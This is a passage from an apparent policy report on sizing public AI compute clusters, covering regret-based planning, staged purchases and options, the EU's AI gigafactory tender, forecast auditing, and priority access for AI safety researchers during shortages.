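A single value per GPU-hour also doesn't reflect how losses grow. In the expert panel's report for the UK government (2015), the value of lost load is a "complex function" of the size, frequency, length and severity of power cuts, and of how much warning customers get. According to Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025), the value of lost load suits short cuts but understates the harm of long ones. The cluster's worst shortage lasts a year, so a value taken from short delays would be too low.

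Frontier Economics' *The case for changing the GB Electricity Reliability Standard* found signs that a combination of reliability measures would work better than one, but no settled way to set several targets at once. A compute programme could start with two limits on unserved GPU-hours, one for an average year and one for the worst year in ten.

### Which mistake is worse

People who worry most about buying too much point out that chips lose value fast. Britain's calculation assumes that a gas turbine lasts 25 years, and shortening that to 20 would raise the yearly cost of buying it by only about 9 per cent. The assumed life of a chip matters much more. At the same 7.5 per cent annual rate, a $35,000 chip costs about $1.54 an hour if it stays useful for three years, $0.99 for five years and $0.63 for nine, excluding buildings, power and staff.

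Nobody knows which of these lifetimes is right. The investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, has accused big technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that their chips last too long, as Jeong reported. But the cloud company CoreWeave has recently rented out A100s, which date from 2020, under contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that freely downloadable models keep older chips useful because these models can run cheaply on rented hardware. Ornn sells data on compute prices, so it benefits from an active market in old chips. Its argument and the CoreWeave contracts also come from a period of scarcity, and old chips would lose their customers first in a surplus.

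The argument for buying too much compute is that lost research time can't be recovered. A student's funding runs out on a fixed date, and a researcher who leaves for a company because the queue is too long may not return. A safety test finished after a model's release can't protect the people who had already used the model. But some delayed work catches up, because a project that waits a year may run on faster chips and use better methods.

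Having too few or too many chips costs less to fix while the rental market is healthy. A government with too few can rent more, and one with too many could rent out the spare ones, at a profit if they cost $2 an hour and rent for $2.74. However, public demand may rise and fall with the market, in which case the government would need extra chips when they are hard to rent and have spare ones when few others want them.

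The people making the choice also have their own interests. The British panel presumes that any grid operator tends to buy slightly too much capacity, because it would take some of the blame for a blackout and pays none of the cost of the extra capacity. The panel has no evidence that Britain's operator has seriously exploited its position. A computing centre is in a similar position, and would also get a bigger machine. A finance ministry has the opposite bias, because its officials don't have to wait for computing time. Stenclik argues that regulators should set the standard and grid operators should work out how to meet it. For compute, the ministry that funds research could set and publish the value of a lost GPU-hour, after hearing from both the centre and its users.

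### Choosing without trusted probabilities

The $22.50 threshold is based on chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent for the low, middle and high levels of demand. If the chances of the low and high levels were 65 and 5 per cent instead, the threshold would be about $33. A planner who trusts neither set of probabilities can use least-worst regret, the method behind Britain's capacity purchases. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost, once demand is known. The planner finds the largest regret each choice could lead to, then picks the choice for which it is smallest. Britain's grid operator prices a capacity shortfall at the value of lost load and a surplus at the cost of new entry.

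For the cluster, suppose a lost GPU-hour is worth $10 and each new block costs $17.5 million a year. The table gives the regret in millions of dollars.

| Demand (GPUs) | Keep four blocks | Add one | Add two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0 | 17 | 34 |
| 3,500 | 0 | 9 | 26 |
| 4,500 | 32 | 0 | 7 |
| Largest regret | 32 | 17 | 34 |

If demand is 4,500, for example, four blocks leave 6.1 million GPU-hours unserved at a cost of $61 million. Five blocks leave 1.2 million unserved at a cost of $12 million, and the extra block costs $17.5 million, so adding it saves about $32 million.

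Least-worst regret therefore recommends a fifth block when a lost GPU-hour is valued at $10, and would do so at any value above about $7. Weighting the cases by probability would justify the block only at $22.50 or more. Least-worst regret is more cautious here because it gives the case with a 10 per cent probability as much weight as the one with a 60 per cent probability. That may suit a government that could not defend a year of long queues, but on average taxpayers would pay more for the block than the shortages it prevents would cost.

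The method doesn't use probabilities, but it still depends on the planner's judgement about which cases to include. Adding a case with demand of 6,500 GPUs, however unlikely, would change the recommendation from one extra block to two. A computing centre that wanted a bigger machine could therefore justify one by adding an extreme case.

Britain's operator has the opposite problem: its list of cases has become shorter because it moved many uncertainties into statistical simulations. The expert panel says this is why the operator had to add a premium in 2025 and 2026 to keep its recommendations as cautious as before. A compute planner should publish the list with the result and also run the test with probabilities. For the fifth block, the two methods disagree only if a lost GPU-hour is worth between about $7 and $22.50.

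## Buying capacity in stages

The case for a fifth block rests largely on a year of high demand that has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The calculations so far have assumed that the operator must decide today. If it can first see how many GPUs people want, it may avoid paying for a block that nobody needs. Britain's power system already does this through the grid operator's auctions, which secure most capacity about four years ahead and top it up one year ahead, when the forecast is better. A compute operator can wait only if it has made the preparations needed to add chips quickly.

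### Slow items and fast ones

A cluster needs a site, a grid connection, a building with cooling, and chips. The chips lose value fastest and are usually the quickest part to add once everything else is ready. An operator can therefore secure the rest early, for the largest size it might plausibly need, and buy the chips as late as possible.

The EU is trying this with its AI gigafactories, the very large clusters it wants private companies to build. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a winning consortium has up to 18 months to open the first phase, but only 12 months to expand to full size once second-phase funding is available. For the smaller of the two site classes, EuroHPC JU suggests 15 to 30 megawatts for the first phase and requires at least 120 in the second, unless the bidder can justify less. Power grows four- to eightfold while the number of chips only has to triple,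 which leaves room for more chips than the minimum.

Bidders have also started on the slow items before knowing whether they will win. In November 2026 the Catalan government released more than 132,000 square metres of industrial land for a gigafactory at Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). The land has other uses if the bid fails.

Slow items also carry risks, because buildings can stand empty, as much of Britain's data-centre space does. An operator can limit this risk by reserving land before buying it, and by designing a building for eight blocks but fitting out only five.

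The lead time also determines how early the operator must order. If demand grows steadily, it should order when the share of capacity in use reaches:

1 ÷ (yearly growth)ⁿ, where n is the lead time in years

| Yearly growth in demand | Chips arrive in 6 months | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 82% | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 58% | 33% | 11% |

The four-block cluster uses 80 per cent of its capacity at the busiest time. If demand doubles every year, the cluster will be full in about four months, so an operator whose chips take six months to arrive is already late. If demand triples every year and the lead time is two years, the operator would have to order when peak use is only 11 per cent of capacity, which is too early to tell whether the cluster would ever fill. Measurements of present use can therefore guide purchases that take up to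 about a year to arrive, but for sites and grid connections, which take longer, the planner has to rely on the forecast.

### Tranches and triggers

A tranche is a part of a purchase that the buyer approves separately. A trigger is a measurement that releases the next tranche when it passes a set level. For the four-block cluster, the rule could be:

A fifth block is worth ordering if the queue of approved work exceeds one week of the cluster's output for 30 consecutive days while jobs occupy at least 90 per cent of the available chips.

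If demand is 4,500 GPUs, the queue reaches a week's output after 38 days, and the operator would place the order about 68 days into the year. If demand is 3,500, a single block would have to stay broken for nearly two months before the queue became that long, so ordinary breakdowns would not trigger a purchase.

The rule has to use both wait times and chip utilization. If waits are long while many chips sit idle, the cause is probably poor scheduling or jobs that do not fit on the free chips, and new chips would not fix either problem. If the chips are busy but waits are short, the cluster is working well, and the operator should order more only if growth and the lead time require it.

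Inflated requests could also set off a trigger, so the operator should count only approved work and scale it down using the realisation rates of past projects.

The ministry should also set aside funds for the next tranche before its trigger is met. Otherwise, a long queue only starts another budget negotiation. Each tranche should expire on a fixed date, so that the centre cannot revive an old plan after demand has changed. A ministry with a distant target, such as Britain's twentyfold expansion by 2030, could release funds for each doubling of capacity only when users are on course to fill the previous one.

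A buyer who purchases in small tranches may lose a bulk discount, and chips bought years apart may belong to different generations and not work well as one machine. A job that needs 3,000 connected GPUs cannot run on three separate blocks of 1,000. The smallest sensible tranche is therefore the size of the largest job the new chips are meant to run.

### An option on the fifth block

An operator can also pay a supplier for an option, which is the right to buy later without any obligation to do so.

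Buying the fifth block now and running it for three years costs $52.6 million, at $17.5 million a year. Suppose a supplier offers the right to add 1,000 GPUs in the third year for $17.5 million, in return for a one-off fee of $1.75 million. The operator watches demand in the first year. If demand turns out to be 4,500 GPUs, which has a 10 per cent chance, it uses the option and the supplier installs the chips during the second year. Otherwise it lets the option lapse. The average cost is:

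$1.75 million + 10% × $17.5 million = $3.5 million

In a high-demand year, a fifth block prevents about 4.9 million unserved GPU-hours. There is a 10 per cent chance of needing it, so the option prevents about 493,000 on average.

| Over three years | Buy the fifth block now | Take the option |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if demand is 2,500 or 3,500 GPUs | $52.6 million | $1.75 million |
| Cost if demand is 4,500 GPUs | $52.6 million | $19.3 million |
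| Average cost | $52.6 million | $3.5 million |
| Unserved GPU-hours prevented, on average | 2.34 million | 493,000 |
| Cost per GPU-hour of shortage prevented | $22.50 | $7.10 |

The option prevents about a fifth as much shortage as a block bought today, at less than a third of the cost per GPU-hour. It is cheaper because the operator pays for chips only when demand is high, whereas the block is mostly surplus in nine cases out of ten.

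This result depends on several assumptions. Demand has to stay at one level for all three years, so that the first year predicts the third. If demand jumped between levels every day, observing it would not help the operator predict later demand. The supplier has to keep its price the same and deliver on time. The operator also has to be able to pay for only one year of use, which is realistic for rented chips but not for chips it has to buy.

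The fee is also invented. No supplier would leave 1,000 GPUs idle for two years for $1.75 million, but a large cloud company could rent them to other customers in the meantime. If a lost GPU-hour is worth $10, the option is worthwhile for the operator at any fee up to about $3.2 million.

The option loses when work cannot wait. In the high-demand case, users go without about 9.9 million GPU-hours during the first two years that a fifth block would have supplied. Buying now is better if a lost GPU-hour is worth more than the extra cost of each extra hour:

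($52.6 million − $3.5 million) ÷ (2.34 million − 0.49 million) = about $27

Below about $7, the operator should neither buy the option nor buy the block now. Between $7 and $27, the option is the better choice, and above $27 it is better to buy now. Useful low-priority work lowers that upper limit, because a block bought today can do such work for three years. If an hour of that work is worth $1, buying now becomes better at about $14.

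The option is also worth less if the supplier fails to deliver when demand for chips is high. If it delivers only half the time, and the operator pays for chips only when they arrive, the cost rises to about $10.70 per GPU-hour. If rents rose by 38 per cent, as they did for AWS's short reservations in 2026, the supplier could earn about $6.7 million more by renting the 1,000 GPUs to somebody else, so the contract needs a penalty for non-delivery larger than that.

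The option is worth more if the site already has power and cooling. If the operator could install the chips soon after using the option, they would cover the second year as well as the third. The average cost would rise to $5.3 million, but the option would prevent twice as much shortage, at about $5.30 per GPU-hour. If a lost GPU-hour is worth $10, the extra year is worth about $3.2 million on average, so the operator should spend no more than that on having the site ready, unless it has other uses for the space.

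### Contracts and who carries the risk

Power companies have developed several contracts that split the cost of a wrong forecast. The compute versions are adapted from these, although cloud companies already use some similar terms.

| Contract | On the grid | For compute | Who pays if demand is lower than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity payment | Customers pay a power station to be available, whether or not it runs | A government pays a cloud company to keep GPUs available | The buyer, up to the payment |
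| Take-or-pay | A customer pays for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less | A government rents GPUs with a minimum bill, or a research team commits to use a share of its award | The customer |
| Deposit or exit fee | A developer pays to hold its place in the connection queue and loses the money if it withdraws | A company pays a refundable sum when it reserves GPUs | The applicant, up to the deposit, and the operator for the rest |
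| Anchor customer | A large user signs a long contract before construction starts | A government or an AI company reserves capacity before the builder orders chips | The anchor for its share and the builder for the rest |

Under a capacity payment, the buyer bears the risk of buying too much capacity and the supplier bears the risk of breakdown. In Britain, for example, a station that fails to deliver during an official shortage pays a penalty. The fee for the fifth-block option is a small capacity payment, because it pays for availability rather than computing.

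A take-or-pay contract moves the risk to the customer. Data centres accepted that risk in Ohio, and the state accepted it in Ghana, where it was still paying for unused power years later. A ministry that signs a long rental with a high minimum bill takes the same risk Ghana did. It can limit its losses by starting with a low minimum that rises only when a trigger is met, or by keeping the right to rent spare GPUs to others.

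Deposits in the GPU market, such as the upfront payments for Nvidia's B300 chips, protect suppliers more than public buyers. A public operator could ask companies that reserve its machine for similar deposits, and ask universities to commit to a number of hours.

Builders of commercial AI sites often have an anchor customer, a single developer that commits to all or most of a site. *Built for Purpose* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, maps the large GPU clusters in the United States and Europe. Among them were one that the cloud company Oracle was building in Texas for OpenAI and one that Fluidstack was building in France for Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer. An anchor customer's commitment makes it much easier for the builder to raise money, but the builder then depends on that customer's survival.

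None of these contracts removes the risk. A cloud company can usually bear it more cheaply than a ministry, because it has other customers for idle chips. It loses this advantage in a worldwide slump, when those customers also cut back, and a supplier that expects a slump will charge more.

### Europe's gigafactories

In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed five gigafactories to train and run the most advanced AI models. Each would have at least 100,000 H100 equivalents, about four times as many as the largest of the EU's existing AI factories, which serve researchers and smaller firms. The Commission planned a €20 billion fund to cover about a third of the capital cost.

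That October, Sieker argued that the Commission had focused on supply and neglected demand. By his count, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. American companies had made 28, and Mistral, the only European developer on the list, had made two. Only developers of this kind need 100,000 chips at once, and Mistral already had a site on the way, so a gigafactory would struggle to find a European anchor customer.

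The alternative was to serve many universities, start-ups and companies with smaller needs. Sieker thought this more realistic, but it would abandon the original purpose, since these users do not train the most advanced models. The sites would also compete with specialised AI cloud companies, several of which are European and often cheaper. He recommended that every bid include an estimate of demand and evidence of commitment, such as letters of intent.

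The 76 submissions the Commission received in June 2025 were evidence of interest in building subsidised data centres, not in using them. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the private sector's response "overwhelming" in a September 2025 speech, quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The number of sites rose to seven after that strong interest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But an expression of interest is easy to submit and not binding, much like an application to join a utility's connection queue.

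EuroHPC JU had planned to open the tender in February 2026 or later, but opened it on 30 July. By then it had changed the plan from five sites to up to seven, each built in two phases. EU funding is firm for the first phase but depends on the next EU budget for the second. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution.

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
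| First phase, minimum H100 equivalents per site | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 in total |
| Second phase, minimum per site | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 in total |
| EU money for the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion in total |
| EU money for the second phase, per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion in total |

The first phase is less than half the size of the 500,000-chip plan from 2025, and the full programme is a fifth larger than that plan. A medium site would open with around 24,000 H100 equivalents, about the size of JUPITER, the German supercomputer that is the most powerful of the EU's AI factories. If demand is lower than expected, Europe will have overbuilt by much less than under the original plan.

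The companies pay for construction, and the EU and national governments buy a share of each site's computing time over five years, starting when the site opens and passes a technical audit. If a site never opens, the EU and national governments owe nothing for its computing. The utilities behind Washington's nuclear bonds, by contrast, had promised to pay for reactors even if they never ran. The EU's contribution cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment.

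EuroHPC JU calls the public authorities a "strategic anchor customer", but they would buy only a small share of each site's capacity. A medium site would receive at least €200 million from the EU and national governments for its first phase, or €40 million a year. That is about $46 million at the exchange rate in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, that would rent about 1,900 H100s all year, or 8 per cent of the site's 25,000. For a large site the share is about 10 per cent. EuroHPC JU expects volume discounts, but even at half the price the public share would be below a fifth. It is also buying extra services, which could raise the price.

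The builder has to find customers for the rest, and the tender rules now reflect Sieker's advice. Bidders must show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent or signed contracts, according to Open Future, a European think tank. The customers can come from anywhere in the world and may include the big American cloud companies, whose services on the site need not meet all the sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that the customers big enough to make a gigafactory profitable may be the ones the EU wants to depend on less.

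EuroHPC JU has something like an option on the second phase. Winning bidders must commit to a plan for the full size, and their price per unit of computing performance cannot rise above the original bid. That cap would be valuable in a year like 2026, when compute rents rose, but worth little if better chips made computing cheaper. The governments pay no separate fee for this cap, so bidders will presumably include its cost in their prices.

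The second phase has no trigger based on demand. Its timetable depends on the next EU budget and a technical audit, not on how heavily the first phase's chips are used. The second phase could therefore add 380,000 chips while the first ones sit idle, or be delayed while users queue. EuroHPC JU could fix this in the later contracts by releasing each site's money only after outside customers have used an agreed share of the first phase's capacity.

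The Commission's case for building ahead of demand deserves weight. The Commission wants to close the gap with the United States and China, Associated Press reported. EuroHPC JU argues in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that a public anchor customer reduces risk enough to attract more than €20 billion of private investment. It also expects companies and public bodies to move their most sensitive work to a gigafactory only if no foreign government can reach the data. On this view, the demand exists, but Europe lacks the facilities to serve it.

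This argument exposes a weakness of triggers. A region without a large machine has no queue for one, and a developer that needs 50,000 chips will go to America without appearing in any European log. A trigger based on measured demand might therefore never be met. The GPU shortage of 2026 also makes a new site less likely to stay empty than it seemed when Sieker wrote.

But a global shortage is weak evidence that European users will want these sites at these prices, and it could end before the sites open in 2028 or later. Starting with 25,000 or 40,000 chips is a reasonable response to both worries, since it would give European developers somewhere to go while the EU learned how many others wanted space. The case for committing to the second phase now is weaker, because the EU could first see whether developers were queuing for the first.

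On 22 October 2026, the Commission moved the tender's deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The original deadline was still three weeks away, and companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of offers does not show that nobody wanted to build. But in September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) had described Spain's bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

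Two more extensions followed. On 5 November EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their national budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Anyone who had already submitted or drafted a bid, for either size, had to enter it again. The deadline for the large sites then moved to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). No winners had therefore been chosen by early December. The Commission expects to choose them in early 2027, and each would have up to 18 months from signing to open its site.

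Delay also has drawbacks for bidders. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* quotes Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid at the telecoms company České Radiokomunikace, complaining that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional. His company had already agreed with Germany's Polarise and Spain's Multiverse Computing to jointly take tens of megawatts.

Those agreements are the sort of evidence that Sieker wanted, but evaluators will have to read them carefully. Multiverse Computing is also a member of the Spanish consortium, along with Telefónica, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS and two governments. It may well need capacity in both countries, but if it does not, adding up the customers in every bid would count its demand more than once, as utilities do when one developer applies to five of them.

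### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Companies bidding for a gigafactory and computing centres that want a new machine both gain from a high demand forecast. A trigger or an option therefore works best when someone with no stake in the result can compare the forecast with actual demand.

The operator should publish the figures because it has the logs. Each year it could publish P50 and P90 forecasts of each user group's demand, in GPU-hours, for one, two and three years ahead, alongside the hours requested, received and used. The ministry should publish the triggers and any decision to ignore them. An independent body, such as a national audit office, should then compare the old forecasts with the outcomes. PJM, by contrast, will check its own data-centre forecasts.

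The auditor should see the calculations as well as the results. Outsiders found the error in Britain's forecast of AI emissions because DSIT had published enough detail for them to divide one number by another. EuroHPC JU could publish the gigafactory winners' demand forecasts after signing the contracts, and report each year how much of the promised demand has arrived.

An auditor also needs a way to score a range. Statisticians use a penalty called the quantile score. For a P90, the penalty is 0.9 times the gap between demand and the forecast when demand is higher, and 0.1 times the gap when demand is lower. Without a penalty for forecasting too high, a forecaster could avoid ever being wrong by publishing an absurdly high number, which is why counting how often demand exceeds the P90 is not enough.

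If two forecasters publish P90s of 25,600 and 86,400 GPUs for the same year and demand turns out to be 20,000, their penalties are 560 and 6,640, respectively. If demand is 60,000, the penalties are 30,960 and 2,640. Over many forecasts, a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by publishing an honest P90.

A ministry that makes only one forecast a year cannot wait for a long record before judging its forecasts, but large errors show up early. If a P90 is sound and the years are independent, demand has less than a 3 per cent chance of exceeding it in two of the first three years. If this happens, the ministry should widen its forecast range before it decides on the next tranche.

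## Safety researchers' access when the size is wrong

Demand exceeds a good P90 forecast about one year in ten, and in such a year the operator has to decide whose work waits. Some of that work is AI safety research, which studies how AI systems could cause harm through accidents or misuse and how to prevent it. Most of the benefit of this research goes to people who never apply for compute, so allocating compute by queue or by price is unlikely to give it the right priority.

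### The work and the chips it takes

Outside the large AI companies, safety researchers work mainly in universities, non-profits and government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, according to its publication *The Alignment Project*. The project funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, and announced its first 60 grants in February 2026.

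Some safety research needs almost no compute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one grant to economists at Yale and MIT who study the rules and incentives around AI systems. Another grant went to physicists at Stanford who want to make training more predictable and plan to test their method "at meaningful scale", which requires chips.

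Experiments often start with an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. A small one with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a single chip. A researcher can then study its internals, retrain it or try to break its safeguards. A very large one with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes. Just holding it in memory takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

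*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a median of four GPUs, in papers on large AI models that leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Only studies that trained models from scratch used significantly more. Security research and work on explaining models, the two subjects closest to safety, did not differ significantly from the rest.

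The published figures are probably too low. Hao and colleagues also surveyed first authors, and 46 per cent of those whose papers gave a number said they had used more GPUs than they reported, partly for experiments they left out. The median project in the survey lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running throughout would use about 11,800 GPU-hours, slightly more than AIRR's Gateway award. Testing a trillion-weight model on 16 chips for a month would take about 11,500. Much safety work is therefore small by the standards of a national machine, and the larger requests come from teams that train their own models or repeat long tests many times.

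Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, roughly 300 times as many chips as Isambard-AI. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them are used for safety research. Gan (2026) assumes a starting share of 5 per cent in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how an AI company should divide its chips. At that share, OpenAI's safety researchers would have the equivalent of about sixteen Isambard-AIs.

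### What governments and donors provide now

The UK government's clearest promise of access is to its own institute, AISI. In 2023 it said that the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, would have priority access to Isambard-AI and Dawn. In its 2025 roadmap, it guaranteed AISI a dedicated track on AIRR for testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and analysing the most serious risks. AISI decides how to use its capacity, but the government did not say how much AISI would get.

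Safety researchers elsewhere have to apply under other categories. Small projects can use Gateway or Rapid Access, but Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* ties the largest awards to the government's science priorities. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lists materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology, and "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". A safety team could apply under the last of these, but it would compete with projects that use AI to make discoveries.

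An earlier call, from June 2025, was slightly more open to safety researchers because its priorities included fundamental AI research, as well as defence and national security (UK government, 2025). Start-ups have a separate route through Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies and gives them time on Isambard-AI.

In the United States, the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer, who do not break the total down by subject. They also found that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on NSF's shared machines between 2014 and 2023. A small non-profit without grant-writing staff would face the same disadvantages as a small college. The new NAIRR operations centre is still working out how the permanent programme will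 run, so it could decide to record safety projects separately.

Donors fill part of the gap. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a free cluster of 256 A100 GPUs for safety research. But according to a 2025 version of its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the cluster was not accepting new users, and its limited capacity was mainly for professors. The Alignment Project launched with up to £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At $2.74 to $6 per GPU-hour, the full £5 million would buy roughly 1.1 to 2.4 million GPU-hours, or 2 to 5 per cent of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year. Shared equally among the 60 projects, that would be 18,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours each.

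These programmes depend on donors and yearly budgets. More than 800 teams applied for the 60 grants. AISI said in February that another round would open in the summer, but by August it had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support the fund. Their support helps, but researchers may hesitate to criticise a company that funds them.

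No government appears to publish the share of its public compute that goes to safety research. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* mentions research on the security of AI agents alongside projects on heart disease, air pollution and sick cattle, but doesn't give hours for any of them. The figure would be easy to produce. Every application to AIRR already passes through one portal, so UKRI could ask applicants to choose a subject, add AISI's use, and publish the hours by subject each year.

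### Too few chips

When a machine is too small, the operator has to ration it, and the selection rules matter more than the size of any one request. Start-ups currently have an advantage because their demand is large and visible. In June 2026, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could deliver about 48 million in a year if they never stopped. The start-ups may have asked for far more than they would use, and some projects may run for longer than a year, but the government still doubled their allocation.

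On a fixed machine, those extra hours must come from idle time or from other users. Nothing suggests that safety researchers have lost time because of the decision. But Sovereign AI could point to economic growth and a queue of named companies, while safety researchers outside AISI have no total to compare with the 67 million.

The UK government's selection principles for AIRR could help or hurt safety researchers. The government wants AIRR to make "big bets over small wins" and to favour projects with real-world impact and clear outcomes. A safety project with four GPUs looks like a small win, and the outcome of a good safety test may be that an accident is avoided. DSIT separately named basic science, national AI programmes and small firms as priorities for access. But another of the principles is to act fast in a crisis, including a security threat, which could move an urgent test of a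 dangerous model to the front of the queue. Sovereign AI's call also lists "trust & assurance" among its subjects.

Safety research may also have a lot of suppressed demand. Researchers who ran a survey while NAIRR was still a proposal told AIhub that academics without much compute had already chosen subjects and projects that did not need it, so they were less worried about access than policymakers expected. If safety researchers have settled for small models in the same way, a reservation based on their past requests will be too small.

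### Borrowing the order of disconnection

Grid operators decide in advance whose power to cut in a shortage. They typically rotate short cuts among ordinary neighbourhoods and disconnect hospitals last, if at all. Using such an order for compute would be an adaptation of grid practice, although many computing centres already run urgent jobs first.

Suppose safety researchers on the four-block cluster need 300 GPUs, slightly more than their peak use in the earlier example, and that this need stays the same whatever other users want. If total demand is 4,500 GPUs, the cluster falls short by 700 on average:

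700 ÷ 4,500 = 15.6 per cent

If the operator shares the cuts equally, every user loses 15.6 per cent of their work on average. If safety researchers rank last, they get nothing all year, because the other users want 4,200 GPUs, which is more than the cluster has. If safety researchers rank first, they lose their 300 GPUs only when all four blocks fail at once, which has a chance of about 6 in a million.

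| Demand (GPUs) | Safety work lost if it ranks last | If cuts are equal | If it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.0006% |
| 3,500 | 18.5% | 3.1% | 0.0006% |
| 4,500 | 100% | 15.6% | 0.0006% |
| Weighted average | 16.4% | 2.7% | 0.0006% |

Giving safety researchers priority adds no compute, so other users get less. At a demand of 4,500 GPUs, other users would lose 16.7 per cent of their work instead of 15.6. The difference is about 409,000 GPU-hours over the year, but a user with an award of 10,000 GPU-hours would lose only about 110 more. Averaged over all three levels of demand, other users would lose about 70,000 more GPU-hours a year, or 0.3 per cent of what they want.

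Other users lose little work only while the protected group is small. If half of the demand had priority, the other half would lose about 31 per cent of its work in the high-demand year. Every group will have a reason to join the list, so the ministry should cap the total amount of protected work and make new groups compete for a place under the cap.

The trade is worthwhile if an hour of safety work is worth more than the hour it displaces. That is probably true for a test with a deadline, because the queue in a high-demand year soon exceeds a week, and a tester may have only a week before a model's release. Demand for compute is also likely to surge when AI is advancing quickly, which is when the tests matter most.

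The argument is weaker for long-term research, which can often wait as easily as a physics project can. Gan's model gives some support for protecting it anyway. In the model, safety knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, so a company should give safety a larger share of its chips at the start. Moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. However, the starting risks are assumptions, and the model describes one leading company rather than a public cluster with small projects. An operator could reasonably give urgent safety tests the same top priority as hospital scans, and guarantee long-term research a minimum amount of compute at a lower priority.

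Priority does not help during a fault that shuts down the whole site. If that happens 1 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, the operator would need about 26,000 GPU-hours a year elsewhere to keep the safety work running. Those hours would cost around $93,000 at $3.53 an hour, if the chips were available at short notice.

### Too many chips

An oversized cluster is good for safety researchers at first. If demand is 2,500 GPUs, the four-block cluster has about 1,300 working GPUs to spare on average, more than four times what the researchers need. The trouble comes from how a ministry or an operator reacts to idle chips.

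The operator could rent out the spare GPUs, which would earn up to $31 million a year at $2.74 per GPU-hour. Suppose it rents 1,000 GPUs to a company for three years and guarantees delivery. If public demand then rises to 3,500 GPUs, public users have only 3,000 GPUs to share, less any that break down. They fall short by 700 GPUs on average, or 20 per cent of their demand, compared with 3 per cent if the operator had not rented out the 1,000. If the operator cuts every public user's share by the same proportion, safety researchers also go without 20 per cent of the GPUs they need.

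Disconnecting paying customers first solves most of this. The operator can sell the spare time on terms that let it take the chips back when public users need them, much as some grids pay factories to accept being cut off. Customers would pay less for such a contract. In the example, a company that rented 1,000 GPUs on these terms would receive only about 400 on average once public demand reached 3,500.

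No public record appears to show paying users displacing safety researchers on a national machine, so this is a risk rather than an established pattern. But there is pressure to keep machines full. The UK government admitted that its past allocation had favoured high use over high impact, and promised to prioritise important work "rather than simply filling machines". It also plans to look for private partners that could build and possibly operate new AIRR machines. A private operator would have a stronger reason to sell spare hours, so the contract should set the order in which users are disconnected before the machine opens.

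The other reaction is to cut the budget. British spending on AIRR is due to rise to more than £300 million in 2029, so a finance ministry that saw idle chips in 2027 could still cancel much of the expansion. Suppose the ministry retires one of the four blocks after a year of low demand and does not replace it. If demand then rises to 3,500 GPUs, the remaining three blocks fall short by about 650 on average, or 19 per cent. Safety researchers would then face the same rationing as if the government had bought too little from the start. Guaranteeing them a minimum helps only if it is a fixed number of GPUs, because a percentage of the machine would shrink with it.

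### Idle reservations and stretched labels

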